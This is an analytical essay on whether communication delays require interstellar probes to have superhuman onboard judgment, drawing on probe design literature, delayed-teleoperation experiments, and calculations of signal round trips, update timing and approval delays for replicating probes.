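# Do communication delays mean that interstellar probes need superhuman onboard judgment?

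## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star, studies what it finds there and reports home. Nobody has launched one, and the serious designs exist only as studies. The two Voyager craft have left the Sun's bubble of solar wind, but neither is bound for a star. Whatever engine a probe used, its signals would take years to reach Earth from another star, and replies would take years to get back, so its builders could not guide it in real time.

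Radio waves and laser light travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and no known signal goes faster. The resulting delay in communication is called light-lag. For anyone trying to steer a probe, what usually matters is the round-trip time, which is how long a signal takes to reach home and a reply to return. For a probe at distance D, this is 2D/c, where c is the speed of light, or two years for every light-year of distance. The round trip takes between about six and forty-five minutes from Mars, about eight and a half years from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, and nearly twenty-four years from Tau Ceti, 11.9 light-years away. In *Minds and Millennia*, an essay on the psychology of interstellar conversation, Arbib took a civilization "even as close as 100 light years" and calculated 200 years for a message and its reply. From the far side of the Galaxy, the round trip would take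 well over 100,000 years.

Many writers conclude that an interstellar probe must make its own decisions. Some add that its judgment must be about as good as a person's, and a few hint that it must be better.

### Autonomy and intelligence

"Think for itself" can refer to autonomy or to intelligence. Onboard autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out actions without waiting for instructions, regardless of how intelligent the system is. An implanted defibrillator decides within seconds whether to shock the heart, without a doctor's input, yet it can do almost nothing else. An astronaut on a spacewalk who follows a checklist read out by mission control has plenty of intelligence but very little autonomy.

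The defibrillator has what engineers would call bounded autonomy. Its designers have limited it to stated tasks, permitted actions and operating conditions, with a default action for anything outside them. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as capable people do. Superhuman judgment is a higher standard, which requires better decisions than the best human experts would make on most matters that arise. A machine that is only faster, or better at one task, does not meet it.

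The literature does not always distinguish the need for autonomy from the need for superhuman judgment. Hein and Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the most detailed engineering treatment of the subject, opens by stating that large distances require a high degree of autonomy "realized by artificial intelligence", a phrase that covers everything from a rover's rock-spotting software to a machine that founds colonies. It also defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to perform a broad range of cognitive tasks at similar levels to humans or better. Under that definition, a probe that needs general intelligence may not need superhuman judgment.

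### What the probe is for

How much a probe has to decide depends heavily on its job. The least demanding mission is a fly-by, in which the craft never slows down. Project Daedalus, a design study by volunteers of the British Interplanetary Society between 1973 and 1978, planned a fly-by of Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away. A fusion-powered ship would coast there at about 12 per cent of the speed of light and cross the system in days.

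A survey mission brakes at the star, goes into orbit and follows a programme that scientists wrote before launch, based on telescope observations of the planets. Open-ended science requires more of the probe, which has to choose its own questions and methods. A building mission mines local material to make instruments, relay stations or habitats. One version is the replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which builds copies of itself and sends them to further stars. The last kind of mission is contact, in which the probe meets another civilization and has to deal with it on behalf of its makers.

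Writers divide this range differently. Hein and Baxter name four types: the Explorer covers both fly-by and survey, the Philosopher does open-ended science, the Founder builds, and the Ambassador handles contact. Replication doesn't quite fit one type, since they introduce it under the Philosopher but expect Founders to use it too. Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, lists three types in a set of slides, *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (2023): fly-by, on-site exploration after braking, and an encounter with another intelligence, biological or artificial.

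### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the route from light-lag to a superhuman machine has five steps.

1. Humans cannot direct the probe in time.
2. So the probe must decide alone.
3. Nobody can specify all of its decisions beforehand.
4. The decisions that nobody can specify need general intelligence.
5. Human-level intelligence would fall short, so the probe needs superhuman judgment.

A reader can accept these claims up to any point and reject the rest without contradiction, though people tend to move through them quickly, as if the first implied the others.

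Step 2 holds only for decisions that must be made before a reply can arrive. If a probe in a stable orbit photographs something baffling, it can keep orbiting, send the pictures home and wait a decade for advice. Step 1 is true here, since nobody at home can answer quickly, but the wait does no harm and the probe doesn't have to settle the matter alone. Spacecraft already do something similar on a smaller scale when they enter safe mode, in which they stop their planned work, secure power and communication, and wait for help.

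A probe can also act alone without deciding anything new. For example, a fly-by probe that turns its camera when a planet reaches a certain brightness acts without permission, but its makers chose this response years before launch. Such a probe satisfies step 2 but doesn't support step 3.

The gap between steps 3 and 4 is easier to miss. A chess program can handle positions that nobody listed in advance, even though it can do nothing except play chess. A probe might likewise meet ten thousand rocks that nobody has ever seen and pick out the interesting ones with software that can only assess rocks. To get to step 4, an advocate has to show that the surprises would be of unfamiliar kinds, too varied for any collection of narrow systems to handle.

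Step 5 can be tested by considering a crew of good scientists and engineers living at the destination, who would face the same light-lag as the probe. If they could do the job, then human-level intelligence is enough for it, and the distance from home is no reason to require more. Light-lag matters only in the first two steps, since a rock is no harder to interpret at twenty light-years than at ten. The last three steps depend on what is at the star and what the probe's makers want done there.

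If step 5 holds, a civilization that chooses not to build superintelligence, perhaps because it judges such machines too dangerous, also gives up interstellar exploration, or at least every mission that depends on superhuman judgment. If the argument fails before step 5, that civilization can still send probes, but it remains to be determined which kinds.

### Who has argued for it

The history usually starts with Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford radio astronomer, whose *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) suggested that an advanced society would send probes to perhaps a thousand nearby stars, each to wait there for a technology like ours. Later accounts often present such probes as a way to avoid long delays in conversation. *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026), an essay on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, points out that signals between a probe and its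 target would take only minutes or hours. Hein and Baxter contrast the rapid dialogue this allows with an exchange of signals that might last millennia.

The advantage is real, but Bracewell gave other reasons in 1960. He argued that a transmitter on the spot gives a stronger signal than one at home, whose beam weakens with the square of the distance, and that it spares listeners from guessing the right star and wavelength. Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, read this as an argument about economy. Bracewell mentioned slowness once, when discussing hardware. Because moving material between stars takes so long, he wrote, the first probe might as well carry an elaborate store of information and "a complex computer", so that it could converse as well as detect. A simple listening device would have to report home and then wait for a better-equipped successor to make the crossing.

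Hein and Baxter credit Bracewell with imagining a computer with at least human-level intelligence, but his two pages in *Nature* don't specify a level. The closest remark of his that Hein and Baxter quote is about size, that the computing part need only be as big as a human head. Bracewell's paper, the founding text of the tradition, therefore gives a reason for putting capability on board but does not address steps 4 and 5.

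The Daedalus reports of 1978 come much closer to the current argument and give an engineering reason for step 3. T. J. Grant, who wrote the papers on computers and repair, concluded that because ground control could not help, the computers would have to be "captain and crew of the starship" (quoted in Baxter 2013, *The Daedalus Future*). The ship had to last for up to sixty years. According to Gilster (2013), in *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe*, spares for everything that might fail would have weighed up to 739 tonnes, but the payload was 450 tonnes. Grant therefore wanted two five-tonne robots, which he called wardens, to make repairs on board. They would have to reach components that had never failed before, diagnose rare defects and invent new procedures, and the main computer could overrule them.

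The encounter itself raised the same problem. Astronomers might determine the planets' positions only weeks before arrival, and a signal would take nearly twelve years to reach Earth and return, so the ship had to work out for itself where to send its smaller probes. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) describes the fly-by as taking place with no intervention from Earth. That is right for those weeks, but it would overstate the ship's independence during the decades of cruise, when the designers expected the wardens to rebuild equipment or make new equipment on updated instructions from home. They required the machine to have "adaptive learning and flexible goal seeking", which was ambitious for the 1970s, but Grant did not set the standard by comparison with a human being.

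The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler made this argument. In 1980 he claimed that no other intelligent species exists in the Galaxy, because if one did, its replicating probes would already be here. He assumed that a communicating species will develop a "self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level", as quoted on the site Quotewise. He estimated that such machines could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with rockets no better than those of his day. Others had proposed replicating probes before him. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, traces informal versions to 1978 and 1979 and credits Robert Freitas with the first quantitative engineering analysis, in 1979–80.

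Tipler predicts that a technological species will be able to build human-level intelligence, and the main advantage he sees in self-replicating probes is their low cost. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him as saying that the home species pays for a few probes and the copies spread "with no further expense". He therefore supports human-level probes but offers little support for the claim that light-lag makes them necessary. There is also some reason to doubt that copying requires a general mind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a wide range of replicators can be described in no more than 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and often far fewer. Its figure for compressed human DNA is under 10<sup>8</sup> bits, between two and twelve orders of magnitude below its estimate of the storage needed for a human-level intelligence. Storage is a crude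 measure, and a bacterium dividing in warm broth has an easier task than a factory that must find its own ore, but bacteria do replicate without a general mind.

Ellery's recent review in *Progress in Aerospace Sciences* is the clearest source for an explicit argument from delay to something like human intelligence. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* quotes him at length. He writes that interstellar distances rule out human intervention because downloading the diagnostic data and sending up a software fix would take years. He says exploration on the spot requires "near-human level capabilities", which is slightly below the human standard, and he applies this requirement to *full* autonomy after the craft has braked into the target system. The cruise is easier, and he makes an exception for a rapid fly-by that needs no self-repair. Ellery's article thus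 supports step 4 for some missions but does not support step 5.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*, a preprint that extends a 2013 symposium report, Eray Özkural (2018) designs a probe around artificial general intelligence, for launch to Tau Ceti or Gliese 667C in 2040. He argues in one sentence that, because of the communication delay, the mission requires an intelligent control system for navigation, science and emergencies. He then proposes three possible levels of intelligence for that system. At the lowest, a general-purpose program that "acts like an animal" manages a set of narrow systems, one for each desk in a mission control room. The middle level is a human-level scholar with the equivalent of university degrees in the relevant fields. The highest is a self-improving "trans-sapient" agent, which he also calls an artificial starfleet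 captain, able to invent solutions much faster than people can.

Özkural suggests that an AI captain might recover from faults that would otherwise take a large community of human scientists to solve. He lists this among the benefits of an AI controller, but his requirement is lower. He writes that biological astronauts would "fit the bill", which implies that human-level intelligence would be enough. His objection to astronauts is the mass of the crew quarters and life support.

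Hein and Baxter say that most applications of interstellar probes do not need artificial general intelligence, because narrow but high-performance systems could in principle do the specific tasks. They therefore do not accept step 4 for most of the missions they consider. Their basic Explorer has capabilities close to those of existing interplanetary craft, though they allow that some missions, including the Founder's, may call for more general abilities. They say that replicating probes and probes that talk with extraterrestrials would require intelligence similar to that of humans "or even superior in broad task categories", and that space colonies and the remaking of whole planets would need a broad range of abilities at levels similar or superior to ours. A defender of step 5 would want to quote these passages, but a machine at the human level would meet both requirements, because both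 are worded with "or".

In *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future* (2015), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Tomislav Miletić urges humanity to build a probe with general intelligence that combines Bracewell's messenger with von Neumann's replicator. He writes that such a machine might be the only agent in our society with adequate capabilities for "profound cosmic exploration", and that contact might require minds radically unlike our own. Taken at face value, this means human abilities are inadequate, which is essentially step 5. But he says only "might" in both cases, and he bases neither claim on light-lag. His reasons are that space is lethal to creatures like us and that alien minds may be beyond our understanding. He notes that a nearby probe would shorten the exchange to light-minutes, but treats this as a convenience of being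 there.

None of these writers explicitly claims that step 5 follows from communication delay. Özkural treats superhuman ability as a bonus, Hein and Baxter treat it as one of two acceptable levels, and Miletić treats it as a possibility that he reaches by a different argument. Anyone who wants to defend the step will have to supply most of the argument themselves.

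## What kinds of human direction do the delays rule out?

Step 1 of the argument, that humans cannot direct the probe in time, depends on what counts as directing. People direct machines in at least four ways. They can steer, watching the machine and correcting it as it moves. They can set a goal, let the machine carry it out and then review the result, which engineers call supervisory control. They can revise the machine's software or the policies it follows. And they can require it to wait for approval from home before a major step, such as landing or starting to mine.

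Voyager 1 is too far away to steer from Earth in real time, but its ground team still runs it. On 18 November 2026 it reached a distance of one light-day, almost 25.9 billion kilometres, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe is about to reach a distance of 1* (2026). A question and its answer now take two days. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the team worked out which devices to switch off and which to switch on to keep the propellant from freezing as the power supply shrank.

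### Moving and waiting

Engineers studied delayed control in the 1960s with the Moon in mind. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back. William Ferrell, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that people could handle objects with a remote arm despite a delay, which some had supposed impossible. His thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), began a series of experiments at the institute under Thomas Sheridan.

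Ferrell's subjects worked a simple device that could move in two directions and grasp. They soon stopped trying to steer it continuously. Instead, they made a move without feedback, waited one full delay to see the result, and then made the next move, a strategy that became known as "move and wait". They used it so consistently that Ferrell could predict the total time for a job as roughly T<sub>0</sub> + Nτ, where T<sub>0</sub> is the time the job took without delay, N is the number of separate moves and τ is the length of the delay.

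Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, checked this on a more realistic arm with six degrees of freedom. His three subjects watched the arm on video delayed by 3.5 seconds as they stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Move-and-wait worked again, and the time taken still rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay did the most harm during final positioning, which needed the most precision.

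Continuous steering becomes impractical at much shorter delays. In a later simulation, operators abandoned it at a delay of a quarter of a second, the time a signal takes to travel about a tenth of the way to the Moon and back. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that delayed continuous force feedback to the operator's controlling hand makes the system unstable.

The experiments used delays of seconds, but the waiting term applies at any distance because it is simple arithmetic. For a job of ten moves, it gives these waiting times:

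| Place | Round-trip time | Waiting time for ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 1 to 7.5 hours |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 2 days | 20 days |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 85 years |
| A star at 100 light-years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| A star at 10,000 light-years | 20,000 years | 200,000 years |

Stacking one block on another could easily take ten moves, and even at the nearest star, waiting to see the result of each move would take years. Light-lag therefore rules out steering a probe's work move by move at any other star, including the slow steering that would still work on the Moon.

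### Goals in place of movements

Operators cannot shorten the delay, but they can reduce the number of moves. Ferrell and Sheridan based supervisory control on this idea in a 1967 article in IEEE Spectrum. In their scheme, a computer at the remote site handled feedback and routine decisions, while a person at home set a sequence of subgoals and stepped in when the machine reached its limits. Each command covered more work, so the operator waited less often. The operator also had a local computer model of the remote machine for testing commands before sending them.

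McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had already tried a small version. His subjects moved a simulated block into a hole on a computer screen and could use three automatic routines: one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower the block and let go. The routines eventually helped, but at first they did not reduce the total number of commands, because people took less care over the parts they still did by hand. When a routine was unreliable, people kept calling up the display to check on it.

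The person in this arrangement contributes an idea about how to divide the problem. In one example from the IEEE Spectrum article, a gripper has to move a block past a second block that is in the way. A computer searching every arrangement of gripper and blocks has to consider two million states. If a person first says "move the other block aside", the job splits into two searches of 20,000 states each. A delay makes this advice little less useful if the blocks stay where they are.

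Ferrell and Sheridan also noted that as the delay grows, the fastest way to finish a job leaves more and more of the decisions to the machine. They still preferred to keep "a small but finite amount of supervision" while relying heavily on the machine. With no supervision, they wrote, the machine would need "the same goals and ability as the system supervisor", at least if its makers wanted it to cope with tasks they had not defined in detail. This argument is an early version of steps 3 and 4, and its standard is the human supervisor.

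Earth could give a probe at Proxima only a little direction. An orbiter that worked for fifty years could complete five exchanges with Earth, so each command would have to cover most of a decade's work. "Map the second planet, then send back data on the ten strangest places" would be a reasonable command on that schedule if the orbiter could carry it out.

Long delays make it hard to direct repairs from Earth. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, repairing a complex system may take a great deal of communication. Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data in November 2023, and engineers had normal science running again by June 2024 (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). That was long enough for messages to make about a hundred round trips. The engineers may have needed far fewer, but a hundred round trips between Earth and a probe at Proxima would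 take 850 years.

### Instructions that overtake the probe

Delay matters much less for software updates, because engineers on Earth can send them without waiting for a query from the probe. Radio signals travel faster than any probe, so an update sent years after launch can still catch up with the probe on its way.

Suppose a probe travels to a star at distance D at a steady speed v = βc, where β is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. We ignore the time it spends speeding up and slowing down, and measure all times on clocks at home.

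1. The probe arrives at time D/(βc). For Proxima, at 4.25 light-years, and a speed of 0.1c, that is 42.5 years after launch.
2. A signal from home needs D/c, or 4.25 years, to cover the same distance. The last instruction that can arrive with the probe therefore leaves in year 42.5 − 4.25 = 38.25.
3. Whoever writes that instruction has only the telemetry that has reached home by then. A report that the probe sends at time t comes from a distance of βct and takes βt to get back, so it arrives at t(1 + β).
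4. Setting t(1 + β) equal to 38.25 gives t = 34.77. The newest report behind the instruction left the probe in year 34.77.
5. By the time the instruction arrives, that report is 42.5 − 34.77 years old, or about 7.7 years.

If a probe travels at speed βc to a target at distance D, it arrives at time D/(βc) after launch. An instruction that arrives with it must leave home at D/(βc) − D/c. The newest telemetry that instruction can be based on left the probe at time t, where t(1 + β) = D/(βc) − D/c, so t = D(1 − β)/(βc(1 + β)). When the probe arrives, that telemetry is 2D/(c(1 + β)) old.

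This is slightly less than the round-trip time, because the probe was closer to home when it sent the report. Instructions to a faster probe would be based on more recent telemetry, but there would be less time to send them. At half the speed of light, the telemetry would be 5.7 years old, but the last useful instruction would have to leave home only 4.25 years after launch, before engineers had learned much that was new.

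Old information is more useful for some subjects than for others. Telescopes at home see Proxima's planets in light that left them 4.25 years earlier, so an instruction based on their latest view relies on information that is 8.5 years old when it arrives. That is recent enough for an orbit, which astronomers can calculate forward, but too old for a dust storm. The instruction can also draw on everything engineers and scientists have learned between launch and the day it leaves, so a probe could reach Proxima with software 38 years newer than its hardware.

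The probe can also ask questions during the cruise. If it sends a question at time t after launch, the answer arrives at t(1 + β)/(1 − β), or 1.22t at 0.1c. A question sent in year 10 gets its answer in year 12.2, and one sent in year 30 gets its answer in year 36.7. If the probe sends its first question at the end of year 1 and each later one when the previous answer arrives, it can complete 18 exchanges on the way to Proxima. The thousand-year cruise to a star 100 light-years away allows 34, but half of them fall within the first 32 years.

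### Sending a newer mind

Hein and Baxter take the idea of updates furthest with their "traveling AI". If AI on Earth advances quickly after launch, people could transmit a newer AI to the probe. The new AI could explore the star system and then return by radio, or go on to another probe at another star. They present this as an extension of how engineers already update software on spacecraft in flight.

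The idea of sending the probe a whole new mind is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper. That passage says that today's probes mostly wait for orders when they meet something new, and that light-lag means this "would not be an option" for a probe to Alpha Centauri. But people at home who could send the probe a new mind could also send it an order.

Most of the conflict goes away once replies are distinguished from software updates. A reply to a surprise takes a full round trip, because the probe must first report what happened. An update takes only a one-way trip, and the probe can keep working until it arrives. Even so, Hein and Baxter's "not an option" is too strong as a general rule. They apply it to orbital insertion, which certainly cannot wait years for advice, but also to maintenance and upgrades during a cruise of decades, some of which could.

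Being able to transmit an AI to the probe later removes one reason for putting a general mind on board at launch. A probe with bounded autonomy could reach Proxima in year 42.5 and begin a survey its makers had planned. Its first reports would reach home in year 46.75. If people then decided that a more capable mind was needed, and had one ready to transmit, its first bits would arrive in year 51. People uneasy about sending such a mind to another star could therefore wait to decide until they knew what was there.

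Mission planners could not put off choosing the hardware until after launch, unless the probe could build a better computer itself. Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with computing power similar to a human brain's would have a mass of dozens to hundreds of tons in 2050–2060. A small probe might be unable to run the new software sent from Earth. The probe would also need a way to restore its old software if the new version failed, since the next correction would be more than eight years away.

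### Limits other than delay

A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) liked the idea of transmitting minds, provided someone solved the bandwidth problem. Bandwidth is a separate problem from light-lag, which delays the arrival of the first bit. The data rate then determines how much longer the rest take to arrive.

When Voyager 1 was about 17 light-hours away, it typically sent data at 160 bits per second, using a transmitter of about 23 watts, to dishes 34 and 70 metres across, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Spacecraft Embarks on Historic Journey Into Interstellar Space*. At that rate, a gigabyte takes 19 months and a terabyte nearly 1,600 years. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, as Bracewell pointed out, so the same equipment at Proxima would send roughly one bit every eight hours.

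More money and better engineering can raise the data rate, though they can't reduce light-lag. Making the dishes at both ends 47 times wider would restore the 160 bits per second, but the 70-metre dish would then be more than three kilometres across. Instructions can be sent at higher data rates than reports, because the transmitter at home can draw on far more power than a probe can carry. Sending a terabyte within a year would take about 250,000 bits per second. With dishes of the same size, maintaining a given data rate takes about 550 times as much power at 100 light-years as at Proxima, and about 5.5 million times as much at 10,000 light-years.

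Low data rates threaten the travelling AI first. They hardly affect approval, since a "yes" or "no" takes only a few bits, plus whatever the probe needs to verify the sender. Supervisory control also needs little data, because a goal is short. McCandlish found that operators did about as well with intermittent pictures as with continuous ones and suggested that a low-capacity visual channel might be enough.

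Someone also has to be listening when the probe's signals reach Earth. Voyager's operators have kept going for 49 years. Foust puts the current cost at $5–7 million a year, and NASA is reconsidering its near-automatic extensions of old missions. The first news from a probe at Proxima would arrive after 46.75 years, which is less time than Voyager has already been operated. For a star 100 light-years away, the wait at the same probe speed would be 1,100 years.

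If the institution dies, a probe that needs its approval to start mining will never mine, but one that may start unless the institution objects within a set time will go ahead. The probe's makers would have to choose between these rules before launch, or at least while they could still send updates.

### At 4, 100 and 10,000 light-years

At about four light-years, steering is impossible, but the other three kinds of direction remain possible. People on Earth can set goals for years of work at a time, replace software on the way and after arrival, and approve or reject any step that can wait eight and a half years. The people who ask a question can expect to read the answer. Step 1 is therefore false as a general statement about probes to the nearest stars, though it is true of anything urgent.

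At 100 light-years, supervisory control has to pass from one generation to the next. Whoever sets a goal will be dead long before the result comes back, and a probe would have to work for a thousand years to complete five exchanges. Software revision is more practical. If the probe travels at 0.1c, the update that arrives as it reaches its destination would be based on telemetry 182 years old, but would include 900 years of progress since launch. Humans could still approve steps that can wait two centuries, such as sending copies of the probe to further stars, if an institution at home lasts that long and remains committed to the mission.

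At 10,000 light-years, a signal's round trip takes 20,000 years, which is longer than people have been farming. Supervisory control is impractical because no one can usefully review a result and set the next goal at such long intervals. One-way revision is still physically possible, but if an update reached the probe just as the probe reached its destination, the newest telemetry behind the update would be about 18,000 years old. Its writers would also be revising a machine that their remote ancestors had built. People at home could still forbid a step, provided the probe was built to wait 20,000 years for permission and to treat silence as a refusal.

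## Which decisions cannot wait for an answer from home?

How far step 2 is true, that the probe must decide alone, depends on how long each decision can wait. A probe has to make a decision itself only if two conditions hold:

1. The decision deadline, which is the time until the chance is lost or harm is done, is shorter than the round-trip time.
2. Pausing is not an acceptable default.

The second condition matters because missing a deadline is sometimes tolerable. Suppose an orbiter at Proxima Centauri sees a volcanic plume that will fade within a month. No reply from Earth could arrive in time, but if the orbiter does nothing, it loses one set of pictures and can continue its other work. Its makers would probably want it to photograph the plume without waiting for a reply, but they don't have to allow this, and might forbid it if a closer look meant flying through the plume.

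The round-trip signal time is the minimum delay, since people at home also need time to think. If a committee takes two years to agree, a probe at Proxima can use its advice only for decisions that can wait ten and a half years.

A problem that can wait for advice from Earth at one star may be an emergency at a more distant one. If a leak will empty a coolant tank in fifty years, a probe at Proxima has plenty of time to consult Earth. At a star 100 light-years away, the tank would be empty 150 years before the first advice arrived. Step 2 therefore applies to more decisions the farther a probe goes.

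### Reversibility and stakes

The deadline rule identifies the decisions a probe must make itself. Its makers may also let it make decisions that could wait for Earth, depending on how much is at stake and whether anyone could undo a mistake. An orbiter could ask Earth which of two craters to photograph first, but it would wait eight and a half years for an answer about a choice it could correct on its next orbit. Sending a copy of itself to another star is much harder to undo, so a probe's makers may want it to ask first, even if the mission loses a lot by waiting.

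The table applies these tests to a probe at Proxima.

| Decision | Time available | Is pausing acceptable? | Cost of a wrong choice | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-by pointing | Seconds to days | No | Lost observations, with no second pass | Probe |
| Braking | Start date known years ahead; the burn itself may take years | No | Loss of the survey | Home sets the date; probe controls the burn |
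| Orbit insertion | Minutes to hours | No | Loss of the probe | Probe |
| Debris avoidance | Less than a second to days | No | Damage or loss of the probe | Probe, if there is time to react at all |
| Urgent fault | Seconds to months | Only once the probe is safe | Possible loss of the probe | Probe makes itself safe; home can direct the repair |
| Choice of landing site | Decades | Yes | Loss of the lander | Home |
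| Mining | Decades | Yes | Lasting damage to the site and to any life there | Home |
| Building a copy | Decades or longer | Yes | Wasted material, though work can stop | Home |
| Launching a copy | Decades or longer | Yes | A new probe that may be beyond recall | Home |
| Contact | Unknown, since the other side may set it | Often | Possibly grave and permanent | Home, unless the other side forces a quick response |

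### Passing through at speed

A fly-by probe has the least time to make decisions. At 0.2c it covers one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in about 42 minutes. At the 0.12c planned for Daedalus, it takes about 69 minutes.

*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm of 1,000 laser-driven probes, each weighing a few grams, that would fly past the planet Proxima b at 20% of the speed of light. The close fly-by would last less than a minute and leave only seconds to change the observing schedule.

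The approach gives more warning. The probes could detect the planet about 300 days before the encounter, start searching for its moons about eight days before, and see it as a disc 14.6 hours before. But to get an answer from Earth in time, the swarm would have to send its question roughly seven years before the encounter, which is too early to ask about anything the cameras discover on approach.

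Eubanks and colleagues therefore leave the rescheduling to software on the probes. If the planet turned out to be covered in cloud, for example, the software could spend less time photographing craters and more time studying the weather. The choice is urgent, but the software makes it using scientific priorities that people set largely or entirely before launch.

After the encounter, the swarm would hold many terabytes of data but could send home only about 3.4 gigabytes in the year set aside for transmission. The plan has software choose what to send. The deadline rule doesn't strictly require this, because the swarm could send a sample, keep the rest in memory and wait for scientists to say what they wanted. Since the swarm would still be flying away from Earth, their reply would reach it about 10.6 years after the encounter. By then it would be 50 percent farther from Earth than at the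 encounter, which would cut its data rate by more than half, and its nuclear batteries would be weaker. The swarm would therefore return much less data if it waited, but it could wait if its memory survived.

Some dangers come too fast for any decision. Eubanks and colleagues estimate that a dust grain would hit each probe every 3.2 seconds on average. Turning a probe over takes about 17 minutes, during which it travels about 0.4 astronomical units, so it cannot dodge a grain. The probes fly edge-on behind an armoured rim for most of the journey. Their designers choose this protection years before the dust arrives, and a cleverer onboard computer would not improve it.

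### Stopping and staying

A probe that stops at its target star must make some urgent decisions as it approaches. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) allows about four years for the craft to slow from 12 per cent of the speed of light at Barnard's Star. A reply from Earth would take nearly twelve years, so engineers there could not help with a fault that appeared during the burn. They could set the burn's start date before launch and revise it during the cruise, because it depends mainly on distance and speed. But the craft has to make steering corrections itself, because it would fly past the star if it waited for instructions.

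Scientists at home could spend ten years studying maps and choosing a landing site, but the lander would have to complete the descent alone. In Freitas's design, the descent from a low orbit to the surface of a small moon takes eight hours, which is too short for an answer from home to arrive.

Some faults also cannot wait for an answer from home. If a valve sticks open, the probe must close off the line before it loses its propellant. It can then enter safe mode and let the ground team work out what went wrong, if safe mode can last for the whole exchange. On today's spacecraft, that may mean days or weeks. At Proxima, it means at least eight and a half years, and several times longer if the engineers need to ask for more data. A probe that could not stay safe for that long would have to make more of its own repairs, so better batteries and a more durable radio can reduce the need for onboard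 judgment.

A probe in a stable orbit with a reliable power supply may be able to wait for decades. Hein and Baxter's Ambassador probe makes use of this. Centauri Dreams quotes them as saying that a robust enough contact probe "can simply wait at a target star" until a civilization ready to talk appears. Mining, building and launching copies can also wait, unless something else at the star imposes a deadline.

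People at home may even be able to reverse a launch. Suppose a probe sends a copy directly away from Earth at 0.1c, to a star 10 light-years farther on, so that the trip takes 100 years. If the parent probe is less than 45 light-years from Earth, news of the launch can reach home and an order to stand down can reach the next star before the copy does. The copy would have to be built to obey such an order, and people at home would have to decide quickly if the parent were close to 45 light-years away.

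### What it costs to ask at every stop

Waiting for an answer at one star adds little time to a mission, but replicating probes might have to wait at every star, so the delays add up. At 0.1c, a line of probes that crosses 10,000 light-years in 1,000 hops of 10 light-years each would take 100 years per hop, or 100,000 years for the travel alone.

If each new probe consults the previous stop, 10 light-years away, before it goes further, it waits 20 years for an answer. These waits add 20,000 years in all, which is 20 per cent of the travel time.

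Consulting Earth is far more expensive, because Earth gets farther away with every hop. At stop n, the distance is 10n light-years and the wait is 20n years. The total is

20 × (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000) = 10,010,000 years,

or about 100 times the travel time.

A journey of N hops, each of length L, at speed βc takes a travel time of NL/(βc). Waiting at every stop for an answer from the previous stop adds 2NL/c, which is 2β times the travel time for any number of hops. Waiting for an answer from Earth instead adds N(N + 1)L/c, which is β(N + 1) times the travel time. At 0.1c, the wait for Earth equals the travel time after nine hops, or 90 light-years if each hop is 10 light-years, and exceeds it on longer journeys.

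A wait of ten million years may be acceptable, since Tipler allowed up to 300 million years for exploring the Galaxy. But the total wait grows with the square of the distance, so a line of probes that consulted Earth at every stop for 70,000 light-years would spend about 490 million years waiting. A civilization that insisted on approving every hop could explore a large region around its home, but it could not cover the Galaxy within Tipler's limit.

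These figures leave out the time it takes to build each copy. When that time is included, asking Earth for permission to launch adds much less delay. In Freitas's design, a finished factory takes 500 years to build one probe. If the parent asks when it starts building, waiting for the reply adds no delay anywhere within 250 light-years of Earth, because the round trip takes no more than 500 years. The first copy at each star takes 1,000 years, because the machines must spend 500 years building the factory first. For that copy, a request sent on arrival adds no delay within 500 light-years.

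With 500 years of building at each of the 1,000 stops, the totals are:

| Whom each probe asks | Travel and waiting only | With 500 years of building at each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100,000 years | 600,000 years |
| The previous stop | 120,000 years | 600,000 years |
| Earth | 10.1 million years | 10.1 million years |

Asking the previous stop no longer adds delay at any stop, because the answer always arrives before building is finished. Asking Earth takes almost the same total time as before, because at most stops the reply takes much longer than the building.

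The range within which waiting for Earth adds no delay depends on two assumptions. The first is that people at home are willing to let the probe mine and build without permission, and hold back only the launch. If they also want to approve the mining, the probe has to sit idle for a full signal round trip before it starts. The second is that building is slow. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) attribute Freitas's 500-year building time largely to the slow collection of fuel. If a better design cut that to 50 years, the range would shrink to 25 light-years.

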